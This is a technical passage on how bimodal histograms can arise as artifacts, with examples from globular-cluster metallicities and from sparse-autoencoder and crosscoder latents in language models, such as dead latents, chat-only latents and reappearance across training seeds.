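The evidence from other galaxies is less clear. Brodie and colleagues acknowledged that M31 and M87 do not have clearly two-peaked metallicities, but replied that the colour peaks in these galaxies are also poorly separated. Yoon and colleagues had treated M87 as a clear case of two colour peaks. Fahrion, Lyubenova and colleagues (2020), in *The Fornax 3D project*, measured 187 clusters in 23 galaxies and found a curved relation between colour and metallicity. When they applied it to the colours, it implied two metallicity peaks in galaxies of intermediate mass but only one in the lightest and heaviest. They also cite a study of 177 clusters in M87 that found a linear relation.

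Both sides have used data from the same two galaxies, NGC 5128 and the Sombrero. Brodie and colleagues cited spectroscopic studies that found more than one metallicity group in these galaxies. *Nonlinear Color-Metallicity Relations of Globular Clusters. XI* (2022) passed the measured metallicities through a curved relation between metallicity and colour and reproduced the two-peaked colours. The two results are compatible, because a curved relation can deepen an existing dip between two peaks.

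*The turbulent life of NGC 4696 as told by its globular* (2024) reports that there is still no agreed relation between colour and metallicity, but considers its curvature modest for optical colours. *A model for the ongoing subcluster interaction in Centaurus* (2026) mentions both explanations, then fits two normal distributions to the colours and divides 6,055 clusters into blue and red where the fitted curves cross. This is a reasonable rough division by colour, but it does not settle whether the clusters have two origins.

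The claim that two colour peaks are not enough to establish two metallicity groups has held up well. The stronger claim, that colour peaks never require two groups, looks wrong, since NGC 3115 and the Milky Way each have two.

### What survives rescaling

Any increasing rescaling keeps the latents in the same order, so it preserves their percentiles, their rank correlations with other scores, and the chance that a random member of one known group outscores a random member of another. Parks and colleagues make a similar point about the logicle scale, which cannot change how much two cell populations overlap. Rescaling also does not change the true weights of a mixture, and an interval without latents stays empty, though its width may change.

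After taking logarithms, the valley between two peaks generally corresponds to a different original score, so a researcher who discards every latent below the valley may discard different latents.

A deeper valley is harder to remove by rescaling. If the valley's floor is a fifth as high as the peaks on either side, the formula $f/g'$ shows that a valley remains as long as $g$ is less than five times as steep at each peak as at the floor. A shallow valley, such as the 13% dip between two equal normal groups 2.5 standard deviations apart, can disappear if $g$ is 15% steeper at one of the peaks than at the floor.

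A split is therefore more convincing if it appears on every scale that a researcher could justify without having seen the histogram. For firing frequency, the logarithm is justified if ratios matter, and the raw frequency is justified if the question is how much each latent adds to the number active per token. For a share, both the share and its log-odds are reasonable. Ranks can't show a split because their distribution is always flat. Scales with adjustable parameters, such as the logicle, need checking at several settings. *Flow Cytometry Bioinformatics* describes a comparison of such scales whose results came into doubt because its software had set the logicle's parameters differently from other programs.

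*In search of noise-induced bimodality* applies this kind of check to published data on cells exposed to a growth factor. The two peaks passed the check at the two higher doses but not at the lowest.

A split that passes the check is not an artifact of the formula, but it can still come from a single starting population. *Globular cluster metallicity distributions in the E-MOSAICS simulations* (Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues, 2022) reports that 12 of 27 observed galaxies have globular clusters with two-peaked metallicities. In the simulations, none of the galaxies above about 30 billion solar masses started with two peaks, but about 40% ended with them. In one simulated Milky Way-sized galaxy, the clusters formed with a single metallicity peak, and the galaxy then destroyed those of intermediate metallicity most effectively.

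## Firing frequency and crosscoder norms: splits produced by training

Training can split latents that started out alike into two groups. This section covers two well-known splits, one in how often latents fire and one in how strongly a shared dictionary's latents write to each of two models. In both cases, changing the training procedure can shrink or remove a peak.

### The ultralow-frequency cluster

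When Bricken and colleagues plotted the firing frequencies of latents on a logarithmic axis, many of the histograms had two peaks. In one run the left peak was near $10^{-7}$, or one token in ten million, and the right peak was near $10^{-5}$. They called the left group the ultralow density cluster. Almost all the latents in the right group seemed interpretable and almost none in the left group did, though this was an anecdotal impression, not a measurement.

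In small experiments the two groups were often perfectly separate. They overlapped in runs with a large dictionary and a strong L1 penalty, but plotting frequency together with the encoder bias and the alignment score still separated them. The common latents had alignment scores close to 1. The rare ones had large negative biases and alignment scores scattered on both sides of zero. A negative bias makes a latent fire less, so the bias is partly redundant with frequency. The alignment score is more independent of frequency and is better evidence for two populations than the histogram.

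Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and summarized the results in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper. About 60% of Nanda's latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and they formed a clear peak of their own. These rare latents had nearly identical encoder directions (97.5% had a cosine above 0.95 with the group's average), but their decoder directions had little in common. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together.

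A second SAE, trained from a different seed, also had a rare cluster, and the average encoder directions of the two clusters had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflects something true about the language model. The recurrence shows that the direction depends on the activations and not just on the random starting weights, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Removing the rare latents lowered the SAE's score for preserving the model's predictions only from 92% to 91%, and Nanda could not find a meaning for the shared direction.

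### Are these latents still dying?

One proposed explanation for Nanda's results is that the rare latents are gradually dying. If a latent contributes nothing useful to the reconstruction, then whenever it fires, the L1 penalty adjusts its encoder so that it fires less. But the latent's weights receive a gradient only when it fires, so its firing rate falls more slowly as it becomes rarer.

A simple model shows how this could produce a peak. Let $\omega$ be the latent's firing frequency, and suppose that each firing lowers $\omega$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$. Over $T$ tokens of training, starting from $\omega_0$,

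$$\frac{d\omega}{dT} = -\varepsilon\,\omega^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \omega(T) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon T + 1/\omega_0}$$

After enough training, the first term in the denominator dominates and the starting frequency hardly matters. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the 8 billion training examples that Bricken and colleagues used, a latent that initially fired on one token in 1,000 and another that fired on one in 100,000 would both end at a frequency near $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Useless latents with very different starting frequencies would gather in a narrow peak, close to the one in the published histogram. Because $\varepsilon$ was chosen to match that peak's position, the match is not evidence for the model.

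The explanation also accounts for the shared encoder direction. To fire as rarely as possible, a latent needs an encoder direction and a bias that keep almost all activations below its firing threshold. If one direction does this best, every dying latent will move toward it, whatever the seed. Nothing pulls the decoder directions together in the same way. When Nanda forced the SAE to be orthogonal to the shared direction, a new rare cluster formed around a different one. This is consistent with the explanation if several directions prevent firing almost equally well.

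If the latents are still dying, their frequencies should keep falling as training continues. In the simple model, ten times as much training moves the peak one unit to the left on a base-10 logarithmic axis. Bricken and colleagues report that longer training did kill off more of the cluster. Their procedure for reviving dead latents would not have reset most of the cluster, because it applied only to latents that had been silent for 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million examples. A latent with a frequency of $10^{-7}$ would fire about ten times in that period.

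Some observations of Nanda's SAE count against the explanation. The person who proposed it checked the encoder biases and found that those of the rare latents were not unusually negative. Nanda also reported that these latents began to fire more often after about 1.6 billion tokens. By 2 billion tokens, most of them had frequencies between $10^{-4.5}$ and $10^{-4}$, still in a separate peak. Nanda had been resetting all latents below $10^{-5}$ every 120 million tokens, which makes the history hard to interpret, but dying latents should not have drifted upward past that threshold. A cleaner test would be to exempt a random subset of rare latents from resetting and track their frequencies to the end of training.

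The case that training produces the cluster is stronger than the case for this particular mechanism. Even so, low firing frequency alone is a poor reason to discard a latent. Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer interpretable latents as they enlarged their dictionaries, so the low-frequency side of a histogram can contain detectors for rare concepts as well as failed latents.

### A recipe with one peak

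Gao and colleagues looked for the second peak in their own SAEs but found that the log firing frequencies roughly followed a single normal distribution. Their training recipe differed in replacing the L1 penalty with TopK, starting each encoder direction as a copy of its decoder direction, and adding an auxiliary loss called AuxK. Among the latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, AuxK selects those with the largest responses and trains them to reconstruct what the active latents missed.

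This is good evidence against a cluster like Nanda's, because Gao and colleagues counted firings over 15 million tokens, enough for a latent with a frequency of $10^{-5}$ to fire about 150 times. It is weaker evidence against a cluster at $10^{-7}$, where a latent would fire 1.5 times on average and 22% of latents would not fire at all. Gao and colleagues also point out that AuxK puts a soft floor under the frequencies at about $10^{-7}$, because latents rarer than that start to receive its updates.

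The result also doesn't show which change removed the peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in dead latents mainly to AuxK and the matched starting directions. Under the dying explanation, the missing L1 penalty would have played a role, but rare latents can appear without an L1 penalty. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, reports apparently dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs, especially in the Matryoshka variant, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. They were more common when only about 15 latents could fire per input. These latents did fire occasionally, and they appeared even though training included an auxiliary loss meant to revive dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* attributes them to the SAEs settling into poor local minima, solutions that small changes to the weights cannot improve.

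### Latents that are dead from the start

A latent can also be dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many kinds of model. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, while 72% died on the protein-structure model AlphaFold3. The difference came from activation dimensions that are large and nearly constant across inputs.

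Let $\mu$ be the mean activation. With the SAE's biases at zero, as they are at the start, a latent's response before ReLU is

$$e_i \cdot x = e_i \cdot \mu + e_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input. If it is negative enough, no input can make the sum positive, so the latent never fires. The severity of the problem depends on $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations of the activation's dimensions.

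For random encoder directions, the first term varies from latent to latent with a standard deviation about $\gamma$ times that of the second term. Over $N$ inputs, the second term reaches roughly $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ of its own standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. A latent is dead if its first term lies further below zero than that, so

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

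For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. The formula gives 2% dead latents at $\gamma = 2$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$, approaching 50% as $\gamma$ grows. TopK can also leave latents dead when their first term is moderately positive, because latents with a larger first term always rank above them. If only 64 of 8,192 latents can fire on each input, up to 99.2% can be dead at the start.

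The same model gives the starting frequencies of the latents that do fire. Let $m$ be a latent's first term, measured in standard deviations of the second. Then $m$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\gamma$, and the latent's frequency under ReLU is $\Phi(m)$. The frequencies are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when $\gamma = 1$ and have a peak at each end when $\gamma$ is larger. At $\gamma = 15$, 44% of latents fire on fewer than 1% of inputs and 44% on more than 99%. Both groups come from a single bell curve of random directions, much as single-peaked log-odds can give two-peaked shares.

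Simon and colleagues tested the account on 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of latents dead at the start was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. They also tried initialising the SAE's shared bias at the centre of the activations, which cancels the constant term. This cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3.

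Training can revive the dead latents, but slowly. Those that ReLU sets to zero receive no gradient, so they can revive only after the shared bias learns the mean. In synthetic data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK does not revive them because it also applies ReLU. It mainly prevents other latents from dying during training.

The latents that died shared only an unlucky starting direction. On ESM3, an SAE with 8,192 latents and a centred bias captured 127 of 187 known biological concepts, against 73 for the same SAE without centring. Researchers studying only the uncentred SAE's surviving latents could have concluded that ESM3 represented fewer concepts than it does.

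Centring the activations does not always prevent dead latents. In the genomic model Evo1, four directions out of 4,096 carry 99% of the variation, and 73% of latents were dead at the start even after centring. Most latents pointed away from those four directions, so their activations were too small for TopK to select them. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally removed the problem.

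Activation outliers probably do not explain the original ultralow cluster, since Bricken and colleagues initialized their bias at the geometric median of the data. Simon and colleagues note that sparsity pressure can kill more latents during training in ReLU SAEs, but they do not analyze this.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

The second split appears when researchers compare a base model with a chat model fine-tuned from it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder for this purpose in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they described as preliminary. A crosscoder reads the activations of both models and computes one set of latent responses. Each latent has two decoder directions, one that helps reconstruct the base model's activation and one for the chat model's.

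Let $b$ and $c$ be the lengths of a latent's base and chat decoder directions. The relative norm difference is

$$\Delta = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{c-b}{\max(b,c)}\right)$$

The score is 0 if a latent writes only to the base model, 1 if it writes only to the chat model and ½ if its decoder vectors for the two models are equally long. Histograms of this score have three peaks, near 0, ½ and 1. Researchers label latents as base-only, shared or chat-only only after training, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out. A standard crosscoder's loss does not require a latent with a short base decoder to be absent from the base model, so the peaks alone don't establish the natural interpretation that fine-tuning removed some concepts, added others and left most of them alone.

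Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this interpretation on Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). They trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat models, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, about 100 of which fired on a typical token.

| Label | Range of $\Delta$ | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
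| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Both columns use the same models and score, so the number of "chat-only" latents depends heavily on how the crosscoder was trained.

### How the L1 penalty produces false chat-only latents

The L1 crosscoder's penalty multiplies each latent's response by $b + c$, the sum of its decoder lengths. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this can give a shared concept a score near 1.

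They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept has size $B$ in the base model and $C$ in the chat model, that one latent responds to it with strength 1, and that errors count by their squares. The loss is

$$(B-b)^2 + (C-c)^2 + \lambda(b+c)$$

The base length $b$ that minimizes the loss is $B - \lambda/2$, or zero if that would be negative. If $\lambda = 1$, $C = 2$ and $B = 0.5$, the true sizes give a score of 0.875, but training shrinks $b$ to zero and the score becomes 1. The same happens to $b$ for every concept with $B$ at or below $\lambda/2$, so the loss can turn a continuous range of sizes into a spike of scores at 1.

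The spike depends on the penalty adding the two lengths. If the penalty used the single length $\sqrt{b^2+c^2}$ instead, $b$ and $c$ would shrink in the same proportion, and the score would stay at 0.875. In practice, crosscoders trained with the single-length penalty do not develop exclusive latents.

The second way is latent decoupling, in which two latents that each look exclusive to one model replace a single shared latent. A shared latent with decoder lengths $b$ and $c$ and response $\alpha$ has a penalty proportional to $\alpha(b+c)$. Two latents that respond on the same inputs, one writing only to the base model and the other only to the chat model, have the same total penalty, $\alpha b + \alpha c$. The reconstruction is also the same, so the L1 loss is equal for both arrangements. BatchTopK favors the shared latent because the pair takes up two of the limited number of active places.

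Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in the L1 crosscoder in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had decoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent some concepts in the same way but use them on different text. In those cases, the separate latents describe a real difference in use, but the concept itself is not new.

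### Latent scaling

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues ask how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base model. For a latent with response $f(x)$ and chat decoder direction $d$, they find the multiple that best fits the base activations $h^{\text{base}}(x)$:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\,d - h^{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2$$

They calculate $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat activations, then divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models contain it equally.

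Suppose $d$ has length one and a latent always fires with strength 1. Then $\beta$ is the size of the concept multiplied by the share of firings on which it is present. If the chat model contains the concept at size 10 on 95% of the firings, $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 9.5. If the base model contains it at size 5 on 38% of them, $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is 1.9 and the ratio is 0.2.

Two versions of the ratio distinguish the causes. The error ratio uses the part of each model's activations that the other latents fail to reconstruct. It is high after complete shrinkage, because the concept is still in the base model but missing from its reconstruction. The reconstruction ratio uses the reconstructed activations and is high after latent decoupling, because other latents already reconstruct the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent truly chat-specific if its error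 ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers also compare the crosscoders over a range of thresholds.

Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed the test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and some had error ratios up to about 0.5. Shrinkage affected frequently firing latents the most, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between error ratio and firing frequency. The same pattern appeared in four other pairs of models. The table lists the number of latents with $\Delta$ of at least 0.9 and the share of these with a scaling ratio above 0.6, which Minder and colleagues treat as falsely attributed to fine-tuning.

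| Fine-tuned model | L1 | False | BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The paper reports a false rate of 0% for BatchTopK in the last two rows, but BatchTopK had no latents above the 0.9 threshold there, so there were no discoveries that could be false.

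### Do the high-scoring latents change the model's behaviour?

A test on the models' outputs gives more direct evidence. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the chat-decoder contributions of a chosen set of latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the unaltered chat model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Adding latents that carry the difference between the models should reduce this divergence more than adding other latents.

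The comparison used 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, taking all the chat-only latents from L1 and the same number of top-scoring latents from BatchTopK. For BatchTopK, the half with the higher $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap over the first nine response tokens measured, while the lower half closed only 6%. For L1, the upper half did no better than the lower half and sometimes did worse.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the L1 crosscoder because its scores covered a narrower range, which makes an ordering harder to detect. All 3,176 of its latents scored between 0.9 and 1, while only 134 of the BatchTopK latents scored that high. But when Minder and colleagues ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling, the better half closed almost as much of the gap as the better half under BatchTopK, so the L1 group did contain important latents, and ranking by $\Delta$ did not identify them.

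The two crosscoders also captured about the same amount of the difference. Adding all the latents from either one closed 78% of the gap over those early tokens and 59% over full responses. The L1 penalty seems to have changed how the crosscoder divided the information among latents more than how much it captured.

The BatchTopK result supports using $\Delta$ as a scale, but it is not evidence for a separate chat-only population, because a steady increase in importance with score would also make the upper half better than the lower half. The count of 134 is also not a good estimate of how many concepts are new. Requiring both scaling ratios to be below 0.4 gives 979 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder and 201 in the L1 crosscoder, which means that many latents that look chat-specific by this standard have $\Delta$ below 0.9.

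BatchTopK has a bias of its own, which favours shared latents. If a shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive latent would reduce it by 1.0 in one, BatchTopK selects the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likewise describes standard crosscoders as favouring shared latents, because their loss rewards accuracy on both models. Minder and colleagues gave each model its own limit on active latents. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the scaling tests did not increase.

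### Could the formula alone produce the three peaks?

The formula for $\Delta$ offers another possible explanation for the peaks. The following calculation is this reference's own. Let $t = \ln(c/b)$, the logarithm of the ratio of decoder lengths. Then

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 e^{t} & t < 0 \\ 1 - \tfrac12 e^{-t} & t \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

which is exactly the cumulative distribution function of the Laplace distribution with density $\frac12 e^{-|t|}$. If $g$ is the density of $t$, the rescaling rule from the previous section gives the score a density of $2e^{|t|}g(t)$. The factor $e^{|t|}$ raises the two ends, so peaks appear at 0 and 1 whenever the tails of $g$ fall off sufficiently slowly.

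Take a Cauchy distribution, which has a single sharp peak and heavy tails:

$$g(t) = \frac{s}{\pi(s^2+t^2)}$$

With $s = 0.1$, the two decoder lengths are within about 10% of each other for half the latents. The density of $\Delta$ is 6.4 at ½, falls to 0.12 near 0.07 and 0.93, then rises without limit toward 0 and 1. The formula has a kink at ½ that splits the middle peak with a notch 0.25% deep, which is too small to see. In a histogram with 20 bins, the last bin holds 1.4% of the latents and the bin next to it holds 0.6%.

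So one population can produce all three peaks, in proportions close to those of a real crosscoder. The Cauchy example puts 73% of latents in the shared range and 2% in each outer range. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 73% were shared, 4.3% chat-only and 1.9% base-only. Some code, such as *crosscoder model diff replication*, instead divides one decoder length by the sum of the two, which gives the logistic function of $t$. This score has no kink, but it still has three peaks under the same Cauchy distribution.

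A histogram of $t$ would show whether the formula is responsible, and the published ranks of a few latents are enough to reconstruct part of it. The scores and ranks that Minder and colleagues list for the L1 crosscoder imply that about 490 chat-only latents scored between 0.90 and 0.94, and about 723 between 0.94 and 0.964. The base decoder's norm is 12% to 20% of the chat decoder's in the first range, and 7.2% to 12% in the second. In each range the lower percentage is 0.6 times the higher one, so the two ranges are equally wide on the scale of $t$.

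If $t$ had a single peak near zero, the range further out would contain fewer latents. A Cauchy distribution would put 39% fewer there, but the L1 crosscoder had 48% more. The log ratios must therefore have a second peak on the chat side that the formula cannot have created. The published ranks are not enough to run the same check on the base-only latents.

Comparing the losses suggests that the L1 loss is the main source of the peak at 1. Under BatchTopK, the scores thin out toward 1 instead of piling up there. Of the 134 chat-only latents, 130 scored 0.939 or less. The highest scored 0.953, so even its base decoder was 9% as long as its chat decoder. If the formula were turning the same heavy-tailed population of log ratios into three peaks, the peak at 1 should have survived the change of loss. Most L1 chat-only latents also had high scaling ratios, which further supports the loss as the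 main source. Fine-tuning still explains some of the latents in the peak, since about a third of them did not have scaling ratios above 0.6.

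## Matching latents across training runs

Latents' maximum cosine similarity (MCS) with another dictionary often has a two-peaked distribution too. For this score, a researcher can calculate where the lower peak should be if the low-scoring latents have no counterpart, because the best match for such a latent is the closest of many unrelated directions.

### What random directions score

Huben trained SAEs on a layer of 128 neurons in a small transformer, with dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 latents. When he scored the 1,024-latent dictionary against the 8,192-latent one, the MCS histogram had peaks near 0.3 and 1. Below 0.5, it nearly matched a histogram for two dictionaries of random directions. The difference between these two histograms was less than twice the difference between random histograms.

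The position of the random peak follows from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the density of the angle between two random directions in $d$ dimensions. In terms of the cosine $c$, it is

$$f(c) \propto (1-c^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

This density has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, and is close to normal when $d$ is large. Let $F$ be its cumulative distribution. The best of $M$ independent random cosines is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $F(x)^M$. With the normal approximation,

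$$\text{average MCS} \approx \frac{e_M}{\sqrt d}$$

where $e_M$ is the average of the largest of $M$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For $M = 8{,}192$, $e_M$ is 3.80, and dividing by $\sqrt{128}$ gives 0.34. The exact density gives 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.025, so random directions produce a narrow peak just where Huben found one. The chance that a random direction scores above 0.5 is less than one in 100,000, so chance cannot explain the peak near 1.

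The number of dimensions matters much more than the size of the dictionary:

| Dimensions | Latents in the other dictionary | Average MCS by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8,192 | 0.33 |
| 768 | 32,768 | 0.15 |
| 2,304 | 65,536 | 0.09 |

An MCS of 0.3 is therefore what chance predicts in Huben's model, but far above chance in a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B. Applying Huben's reading of the lower peak to a larger model requires recalculating the baseline first.

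The lower group that Paulo and Belrose found scores above the random baseline. They trained pairs of 32,768-latent SAEs on a 768-dimensional layer of Pythia 160M and matched the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. For latents whose partners differed between the two matchings, the average cosine was 0.33, about twice the 0.15 expected by chance. These latents may have real but imperfect counterparts. They could also be unrelated directions that share a smaller subspace, since random directions confined to about 150 of the 768 dimensions would also score 0.33.

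Huben suggested that the low-scoring latents could be dead, fitting noise, or meaningful but missed by the larger dictionary. He had no evidence to choose between these explanations, but one of his plots bears on the third. He scored the 1,024-latent dictionary against dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and most latents fell near (0.3, 0.3) or (1, 1). If each larger dictionary had missed meaningful latents at random, a latent missing from one would often have appeared in the other. So any meaningful latents in the low group must be ones that SAEs of this kind rarely learn.

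### How often a latent comes back

A comparison with one other dictionary cannot show how rarely a latent is learned, but a reappearance rate can. The 96 GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared were TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 7, with 64 latents active per token. At a match threshold of 0.7, 52.2% of latents were stable (matched in at least 95% of the other runs) and 9.8% were unstable (matched in at most 5%). The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, and relatively few latents had rates in the middle of the range. (Another table in the same paper gives 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, so the exact shares are uncertain by several points.)

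Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on average on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%, so removing one would do less damage even if both kinds were equally useful when they fired. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. The unstable set then fired about 1.6 times as often in total, but removing it still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions, so low frequency alone doesn't explain the difference.

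They also repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of match thresholds, the stable group nearly disappeared and most latents were unstable, although automatic interpretability scores could still be high. The large stable group therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned, not on SAE training alone. But the control does not show that the unstable latents from the trained GPT-2 resemble those from the random one.

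Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that reappearance rates separate latents into "two empirically distinct regimes". The masking results support a difference between latents with very high and very low reappearance rates. It is harder to tell whether there is a gap between the two groups, because the match threshold can turn a single bell curve into two peaks, much as converting log-odds to shares can.

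### A threshold can make two peaks from one

The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose that each latent has a typical best cosine $m$ with other dictionaries, and that its best cosine in any particular run varies normally around $m$ with standard deviation $s$. Its reappearance rate is then

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - 0.7}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Now let the typical cosines form a single bell curve with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.10, and let $s$ be 0.03. A latent counts as unstable if $m$ is below 0.651 and as stable if $m$ is above 0.749. About 16% of latents are unstable and 50% are stable, while a band of rates from 0.475 to 0.525 contains only 1.3%. The rates have a strong peak at each end, but the cosines have one peak and no gap.

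The two peaks appear because the typical cosine varies more between latents than a single latent's cosine varies between runs. Most latents are therefore well above or below the 0.7 threshold, and only those with typical cosines close to it have intermediate match rates.

Small changes to the assumptions reproduce the published figures. With a mean of 0.767 and $s = 0.038$, the calculation gives 9.8% unstable and 52% stable latents, with an average rate of 0.74 against the reported 0.75. The match in the average is weak evidence, since the two shares restrict it to a fairly narrow range. The threshold also exaggerates differences between models. Lowering only the mean, from 0.767 to 0.60, reduces the stable share from 52% to 5% and raises the unstable share from 9.8% to 65%. A collapse like the one in the random GPT-2 could therefore come from a moderate shift in a single bell curve.

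Paulo and Belrose's results can be used to check whether match counts distinguish one peak from two. With two SAEs, 58% of latents had no match. With nine, about 35% had no match in any of the other eight. That is between the 1.3% expected if every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the eight comparisons and the 58% expected if each latent either always or never matched. A single bell curve of cosines with mean 0.678, standard deviation 0.10 and $s = 0.044$ gives both 58% and 35%.

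The raw cosines are available in this experiment, and Paulo and Belrose report that the matched cosines have two distinct modes. A single bell curve fits the match counts even though it does not describe the cosines, so counts of this kind cannot show whether the cosines have one mode or two.

### The raw cosines

For the GPT-2 SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues published reappearance rates and the effect of changing the threshold, but no histogram of the cosines. A researcher could make one from their 96 SAEs by averaging each latent's MCS over the other 95 runs and plotting the averages. Two peaks with a deep valley between them would be evidence for two regimes, while a single broad peak would mean that the threshold had created the split.

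A threshold sweep contains some of the same information. If the cosines had a gap between, say, 0.5 and 0.7, moving the threshold across it would hardly change the number of stable or unstable latents. If one broad peak covered that range, the stable share would fall steadily as the threshold rose. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the stable share falling and the unstable share rising with stricter thresholds, which has to happen in both cases. The two cases differ in whether the curves have a flat stretch.

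The existing histograms suggest two peaks, but they come from other kinds of comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) includes one for two GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 768 latents and the other with 1,536. The larger dictionary has a cluster of latents with high cosine similarity to latents in the smaller one, while 657 of its latents have no close match. But because the larger dictionary has twice as many latents, many of them would lack a partner even if training were perfectly reproducible.

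The lower peak can also depend on the other SAE's training objective. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained to preserve GPT-2's predictions and its activations in later layers. SAEs of the same type learned similar directions across seeds, but the cosine similarities between directions from different types had two peaks. A latent that scores low in this comparison may therefore appear reliably across seeds under its own objective and be missing only under the other.

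Raw cosines also need checking after conversion to angles. The conversion multiplies the density by the sine of the angle, which is 0.31 at a cosine of 0.95 and 0.80 at a cosine of 0.6. An upper peak at 0.95 therefore stays higher than a valley at 0.6 only if it was at least 2.6 times as high before the conversion. The check is easy to run on Huben's two peaks because they are far apart, near 73 degrees and near zero. It is also easy to run on any dictionary whose weights are public.

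In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, latents with the same partner in both matchings had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, barely above the 0.7 cut-off for counting as shared. The cut-off therefore probably falls within the upper peak, and some of the latents labeled as orphans probably belong with the shared ones. Because the cut-off is a convention, the 42% of latents counted as shared in this experiment may not be the same as those in the upper peak.

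### Different directions in the same subspace

A latent from one SAE can fail to reappear in another even when both represent the same information. Suppose activations vary within a plane, and one SAE describes positions in it with one set of directions while the other uses a rotated set. Both can reconstruct the activations well, but their individual directions may not match. Gerasimov and colleagues propose this as an explanation for many unstable latents and test it in three ways.

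First, they measured how many dimensions each group fills, using effective rank, a dimension count that is higher when the directions spread more evenly. In groups of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of about 498 out of 768, compared with 621 for stable ones. The unstable latents are more concentrated, but they still fill well over half of the space.

They then took the leading dimensions of the unstable group in one run and measured how well these accounted for the unstable latents of another run. The fit was nearly as good as in the original run. A fit this close is impressive when the number of dimensions is small, because 50 random dimensions would capture only 6.5% of the squared length of a random direction. With 500 dimensions, a random subspace would capture 65%, so a close fit means little.

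A classifier gives better evidence that unstable latents lie in similar places across training runs. It was trained to identify unstable latents in one SAE from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on an SAE trained with another seed. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it found with the share of latents it labelled unstable that actually were, was about 0.7. Labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.2. Stable latents come from the same activations, so an influence of the data shared by all decoder directions could not explain this result.

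For the third test, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. They trained TopK SAEs on sums of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

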